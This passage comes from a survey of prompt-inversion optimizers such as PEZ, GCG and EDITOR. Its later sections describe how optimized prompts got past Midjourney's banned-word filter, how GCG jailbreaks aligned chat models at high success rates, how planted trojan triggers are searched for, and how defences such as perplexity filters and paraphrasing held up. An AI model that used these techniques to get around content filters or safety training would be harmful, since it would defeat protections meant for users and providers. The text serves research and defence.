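If CLIP is a poor stand-in for the generator, the prompt can be optimized using the generator itself. *Prompting Hard or Hardly Prompting* (Mahajan, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called PH2P. Like PEZ, PH2P updates a soft prompt using gradients measured at real tokens, but its loss is the diffusion model's error in predicting the noise added to the target image. The prompt affects this error mainly when the image is very noisy, so PH2P trains only on the noisier half of the diffusion steps. It also replaces the usual optimizer with L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss.

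On MS COCO, PH2P reached an image similarity of 0.77, compared with 0.72 for PEZ. It needed both changes to outperform PEZ, since it only equalled PEZ when all noise levels were included and fell to 0.65 with the common Adam optimizer.

Two later methods also go beyond CLIP. *EDITOR* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts from a caption, adjusts the text encoder's output until the generator reproduces the target, and uses a trained model to turn the result back into text. *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dualin, which combines a vision-language model, CLIP and a language model to write the prompt, and also works out the starting noise that would lead to the target image. Both papers include PEZ in their tests.

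| Image similarity on MS COCO | Generator | PEZ | PH2P | VGD | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahajan and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.72 | 0.77 | – | – |
| Kim and colleagues, 16 tokens | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.687 | 0.589 | 0.650 | – |
| Li and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.745 | 0.789 | 0.725 | 0.796 (EDITOR) |
| Liu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.725 | 0.791 | 0.804 | 0.906 (Dualin) |

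The studies used different images and settings, so only figures within a row are comparable. PH2P beat PEZ in three rows and lost clearly in the fourth. That row's study used Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose text encoder matches the one PEZ searches with, which may explain the different result. In the same study, VGD also trailed PEZ at 16 tokens but was slightly ahead at 64, by 0.678 to 0.670. With a language model that took the image as input, VGD reached 0.718 at 32 tokens, compared with 0.685 for PEZ.

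PH2P is also slow. Liu and colleagues measured almost ten hours (35,293 seconds) per inversion, compared with 191 seconds for PEZ and 11 seconds for a BLIP caption.

EDITOR's clearest advantage over PEZ is that its prompts are more fluent. On MS COCO, they had a perplexity of 81, compared with 8,838 for PEZ. Its lead in image similarity, 0.796 to 0.745, depends heavily on the caption it starts from. In a test on Flickr photographs, EDITOR scored 0.784 with the caption and 0.658 without it, while PEZ scored 0.714 from a random start.

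Dualin's 0.906 is the score for a prompt used with the recovered noise. The noise carries the target's layout, so someone who copies only the prompt loses that layout. On DiffusionDB, a collection of AI-generated images, Dualin scored 0.928 with the noise and 0.807 without it, almost the same as VGD's 0.806. The fair comparison with PEZ, which scored 0.720, is therefore Dualin's score without the noise, which is still substantially higher.

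In the same tests, PEZ's prompts kept most of their effect when the image generator changed. They scored 0.725 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.729 on the larger SDXL and 0.712 on PixArt-α, another diffusion model.

### Do gradient methods drift away from real tokens?

In *EDITOR*, Li and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of only 0.167 between optimized embeddings and their nearest tokens, and concluded that each projection can misdirect the search in PEZ and PH2P. Liu and colleagues also object that the optimized embeddings often correspond to no valid token.

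This is a serious problem when someone trains a soft prompt first and rounds it afterwards. It applies to PEZ only in part, because PEZ measures its loss at real tokens and never overwrites the soft prompt with its projection. If the user keeps the best prompt seen during the search, that prompt has exactly the loss the algorithm recorded.

Drift makes the search erratic. Williams and colleagues found that PEZ's typical prompt during a run had a much lower CLIP similarity than those of GCG and random search, though its sharp peaks matched the other two methods. They thought that relying on catching these peaks could be a weakness.

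Drift does not explain the gibberish either. GCG and random search only swap real tokens, and their prompts were just as hard to read in the same study. The only discrete optimizer that produced anything like English included a language model's fluency score in its objective. PEZ's image objective has no such term. When Li and colleagues started PEZ from a caption, perplexity fell from 15,663 to 2,953, still far above that of normal prose, and image similarity did not improve.

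### Vision-language models and auditing

By 2026, asking a strong vision-language model to describe the picture was hard to beat. In *PromptEvolver*, Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL write 60 prompts for each image and kept the one whose pictures came closest to the target. This scored 0.79 on both MS COCO and LAION, where PEZ scored 0.73 and 0.63, and the two tied at 0.64 on Celeb-A. However, Qwen3-VL's prompts were used with a newer image generator than PEZ's, which may explain some of the gap. The paper's own method, which repeatedly combines and edits such prompts, raised the MS COCO score to 0.83.

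In *Beyond the Prompt*, Zheng and Fang (2026) look for concepts that a generator adds but that the user didn't request, such as a red tie on every president. They keep the user's prompt fixed and search for extra tokens that bring the prompt's CLIP vector closer to the average of many generated images. An auditor needs only tokens that point to the hidden concept, not a full description of the picture, the original wording or a perfect copy. PEZ is one of six methods they compare with their own, which needs no gradients and so also works when the scoring model is available only through an API.

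## Word filters and attacks on aligned models

An auditor can use prompt search to test how a generator reacts to words. People can also use it to get around a filter on the words in a prompt, and the PEZ paper's safety section discusses this second use.

### Why banned words have substitutes

Some image services keep a list of banned words and reject any prompt that contains one. Wen and colleagues argued that such lists offer little protection. Their argument has four premises:

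1. The filter checks the words in a prompt.
2. The generator responds to features, the numbers into which a text encoder converts those words.
3. Different words can produce similar features.
4. An optimizer can find such words while avoiding the banned ones.

If all four hold, a user can get the forbidden picture with a prompt that the filter accepts.

The first two premises are true almost by definition because of how developers build word filters and image generators. The third needs evidence, which comes from work on prompt inversion. Optimizers regularly found strings of odd tokens whose CLIP vectors were closer to a picture's vector than that of the prompt used to generate it, so many different wordings can express the same set of features.

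A longer list of banned words does not help much. If a service bans ten tokens out of 50,000, more than 99.8% of all eight-token prompts are still allowed. Banning the tokens most useful for the forbidden picture makes the search harder, but still leaves a huge number of combinations to try.

When the generator is private, the argument also depends on the attacker's encoder producing features similar enough to those the generator uses. The Maryland group searched with an open text encoder and then submitted the resulting prompt to Midjourney, so their demonstration also tested this similarity.

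### The Midjourney demonstration

Midjourney had banned a word because of a copyright problem with a famous photographic portrait. The researchers used PEZ to find a prompt that avoided the word but had features similar to the banned prompt's. Midjourney accepted it and reproduced the image. The researchers then imagined that the service had banned a revealing word from the new prompt, and searched again. They did this for two more words, and PEZ found a way around the ban each time.

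The researchers noted that their prompt seemed to incorrectly associate the woman in the portrait with an armed group. An optimizer uses whatever associations the encoder has learned, including false and offensive ones.

Wen and colleagues concluded that filters should work on features, and suspected that only "complete feature-based content detectors" could solve the problem.

The evidence is one picture on one service. The paper gives no success rate and doesn't compare PEZ with describing the scene in other words by hand, which may work just as well against a word list. One success shows that a filter can fail, but not how often PEZ would succeed with other pictures or services.

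The case for feature-based filters is even weaker. The group supports it by citing a 2022 study by Javier Rando and colleagues, but that study examined weaknesses in Stable Diffusion's safety filter, which already worked on features. An attacker with a copy of such a filter could also add its score to the loss and search for prompts that meet the original objective and pass the filter.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) note in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that researchers have broken detectors of manipulated images even when the defender kept the detector's parameters secret. The ten-person team included all six PEZ authors.

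A filter that inspects the finished picture still has an advantage over a word list, because new wording alone does not defeat it if the picture remains recognizable.

### PEZ as a baseline for attacks on language models

Aligned language models are trained to refuse harmful requests, so an attacker needs text that makes them comply. Until mid-2023, people found most such text by trial and error, and automatic searches for it were unreliable.

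*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) in July 2023, five months after the first version of the PEZ paper. PEZ moves a soft prompt along the gradient and takes the nearest real tokens without first checking that they lower the loss. GCG uses the gradient only to suggest token swaps, then runs the model on many of them and accepts the one with the lowest loss.

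The researchers compared GCG with PEZ, GBDA and AutoPrompt on two open chat models. In one test, an attack succeeded if the model produced an exact harmful text. In the other, the model only had to make a reasonable attempt to carry out a harmful request.

| Attack success rate (%) | PEZ | GBDA | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, exact text | 0 | 0 | 25 | 88 |
| Vicuna-7B, harmful request | 11 | 4 | 95 | 99 |
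| Llama-2-7B-Chat, exact text | 0 | 0 | 3 | 57 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful request | 0 | 0 | 45 | 56 |

PEZ lowered the loss somewhat. When the goal was to make Vicuna produce an exact text, PEZ's average loss was 2.3, compared with 0.1 for GCG. If these are averages per token, as is usual, the typical probability of each correct token was about 10% with PEZ and about 90% with GCG. The texts averaged 16 tokens, so 10% per token was far too low for the model to get every token right.

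GCG prompts also transferred to commercial models. By trying several prompts for each request, Zou and colleagues reached success rates of 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. The Maryland group had presented transfer as a practical advantage of hard prompts, and Zou and colleagues used it to attack models whose parameters they had never seen.

PEZ was a precursor of this work and a point of comparison, but GCG was not derived from it. Zou and colleagues describe their method as a simple extension of AutoPrompt, which already tested candidate tokens. Jain and colleagues, a team that included everyone who wrote the PEZ paper, give a similar history. They say PEZ showed that an optimizer could attack CLIP's text encoder, but that efficient optimizers of this kind "have not been strong enough to attack generative models".

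### Was the comparison fair?

The 2023 test favoured GCG by giving it more computation. All the methods ran for the same number of steps, but GCG tested hundreds of candidates at each step. PEZ ran several searches in parallel to compensate, but still used only about a tenth of GCG's computation, by a rough count from the published set-up. Its searches were also only a sixth as long as those the Maryland group had run for image prompts.

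PEZ also performed poorly in a larger comparison the next year. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, tested 18 attack methods on a shared set of harmful requests. Across the 19 open models on which they ran both methods, PEZ had an average success rate of 29.0%, compared with 54.3% for GCG.

Even the 29.0% overstates what PEZ achieved, because harmful requests with no attack added also succeeded about 29% of the time, averaged over the same 19 models. PEZ raised the success rate on Baichuan 2 7B from 18.8% to 32.3%, but lowered it on Vicuna 7B from 24.3% to 19.8%, presumably because the added gibberish confused the model. These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

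*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 optimizers on four newer open models, with 45 runs per optimizer on each model. Every optimizer had the same compute limit, roughly what one original GCG run uses. The optimizers were ranked by the lowest loss reached at any point in a run, which suits PEZ because it often finds a better prompt during a run than the one it ends on.

PEZ and GBDA still ranked below most of the other methods, and HotFlip ranked last. Two methods that build a prompt token by token also did poorly, although they stopped after using less than a tenth of the allowed computation. The best method, a variant of GCG called PAL, had an average rank of about 3, compared with about 4.5 for GCG. The order was similar when Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the methods by how harmful the models' answers were.

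A version of PAL that picks candidates using random numbers instead of the gradient did about as well as GCG. This suggests that, for this task, testing candidates matters more than using the gradient to choose them. PEZ, like HotFlip, relies entirely on the gradient and tests nothing before moving, which may explain why PEZ falls behind.

PEZ may still have been at a disadvantage, because Ben-Tov and Sharif kept the settings from its original paper, which were meant for other tasks. GCG also kept its original settings, but Zou and colleagues had developed those for this purpose. A different learning rate may not have helped PEZ much, since it is not very sensitive to the learning rate on image prompts, but nobody has shown that this is also true on language models.

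PEZ did better than GCG in Williams and colleagues' tests on images, so the ranking does not apply to every use. The different goals may explain this, since a prompt that captures half of a picture already gets a good CLIP score, while one that brings a language model halfway to complying may still get a refusal.

### Searching for trojans

Defenders use the same optimizers against trojans. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model, so that a secret trigger text makes the model produce a particular output. A defender who knows or suspects the output can use an optimizer to search for the trigger.

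The organizers of the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a competition at the NeurIPS conference, planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 outputs. They gave participants all the outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and asked for the remaining triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports two scores from 0 to 1. One measures how well the submitted triggers force the planted output, and the other, recall, measures how closely they resemble the real triggers.

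| | Forcing the output | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GCG, public code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |

PEZ did badly, but so did GCG when run from its public code. The winning team got nearly perfect results on forcing with an improved version of GCG. One team found that a search went much faster when it started from a trigger already known for a different output. An unmodified optimizer's low score can therefore reflect how people used it as much as the algorithm itself, which is a reason for some caution about PEZ's other poor results.

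No method did well on recall. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17, as much as the winning team. The model responded to many texts that nobody had planted, and similar texts often worked better than the planted triggers. A defender who finds a working trigger therefore learns that the model can produce the output, but not what the attacker did to the model.

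### Defences against optimized prompts

In September 2023, Jain and colleagues tested simple defences against GCG, most of them adapted from research on image classifiers. The first was a perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns too low a probability. Optimized prompts are easy to detect this way because they contain gibberish. On five chat models, the filter caught nearly every attack. It let through all the harmful requests that had no attack attached, but it was not meant to stop those.

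The filter also wrongly rejected about 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% in a stricter version that examined the text in short stretches. The researchers considered this rate too high for a filter that blocks prompts outright, and suggested using it to select prompts for further checks.

An attacker who knows about the filter can try to write more predictable text. The team simulated this by adding a fluency term to the attack's loss, much as the PEZ paper had done for classification. GCG did not optimize well for both goals at once. The best version the team reported succeeded 52% of the time without a filter, but only 32% of its prompts passed the stricter filter.

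Two other defences change the prompt before the model reads it. In paraphrasing, a second language model rewrites the prompt and usually drops the gibberish. Retokenization splits words into smaller tokens than usual, which disrupts an attack that depends on particular tokens.

| Attack success rate (%) | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 5 | 31 |
| With GCG | 79 | 96 |
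| With GCG, after paraphrasing | 5 | 33 |
| With GCG, after retokenization | 52 | 52 |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the attack's effect on these two models, but it made answers to ordinary questions about 10 to 15% worse. The team also showed that an attacker with full access to the paraphrasing model can make it copy an attack word for word. Most attackers don't have this access, and the team argued that defences should mainly be judged under realistic conditions, including how much computation the attacker can use. They estimated that GCG needed between 100,000 and a million times as much computation as typical attacks on image classifiers.

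Adversarial training, in which a model is trained to refuse attacks, failed. Generating GCG attacks throughout training would have taken too much computation, so the team used harmful prompts written by people. GCG then succeeded at least 95% of the time, about as often as before. PEZ was fast enough to generate attacks during training, but they were too weak to be useful.

Mazeika and colleagues solved this problem a few months later. They kept a pool of GCG attacks and updated it a little at a time as the model changed, instead of starting each attack from scratch. GCG succeeded against the resulting model only 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most resistant models until then. The model scored 6.0 on a test of conversation, slightly below the 6.5 of a similar model without this training.

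The protection was much weaker against other kinds of attack. TAP, in which a second language model writes and revises the prompts, succeeded 60.8% of the time against the adversarially trained model and 66.5% against a similar model without that training. Such prompts probably get past a perplexity filter too, because they read like ordinary prose. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that optimization is often unnecessary. On one recent model, a handwritten template scored 72% on their measure of attack success, and adding optimized text raised the score by at most about six points.

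Jain and colleagues warned that their encouraging results might depend on the weakness of the optimizers available in 2023. Optimizers have since improved. PAL outperforms GCG. In *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026), which Jonas Geiping of the PEZ team co-wrote, AI agents designed attack algorithms that outperform existing algorithms. The perplexity filter's success against GCG in 2023 is therefore weak evidence that it would stop an attacker today.
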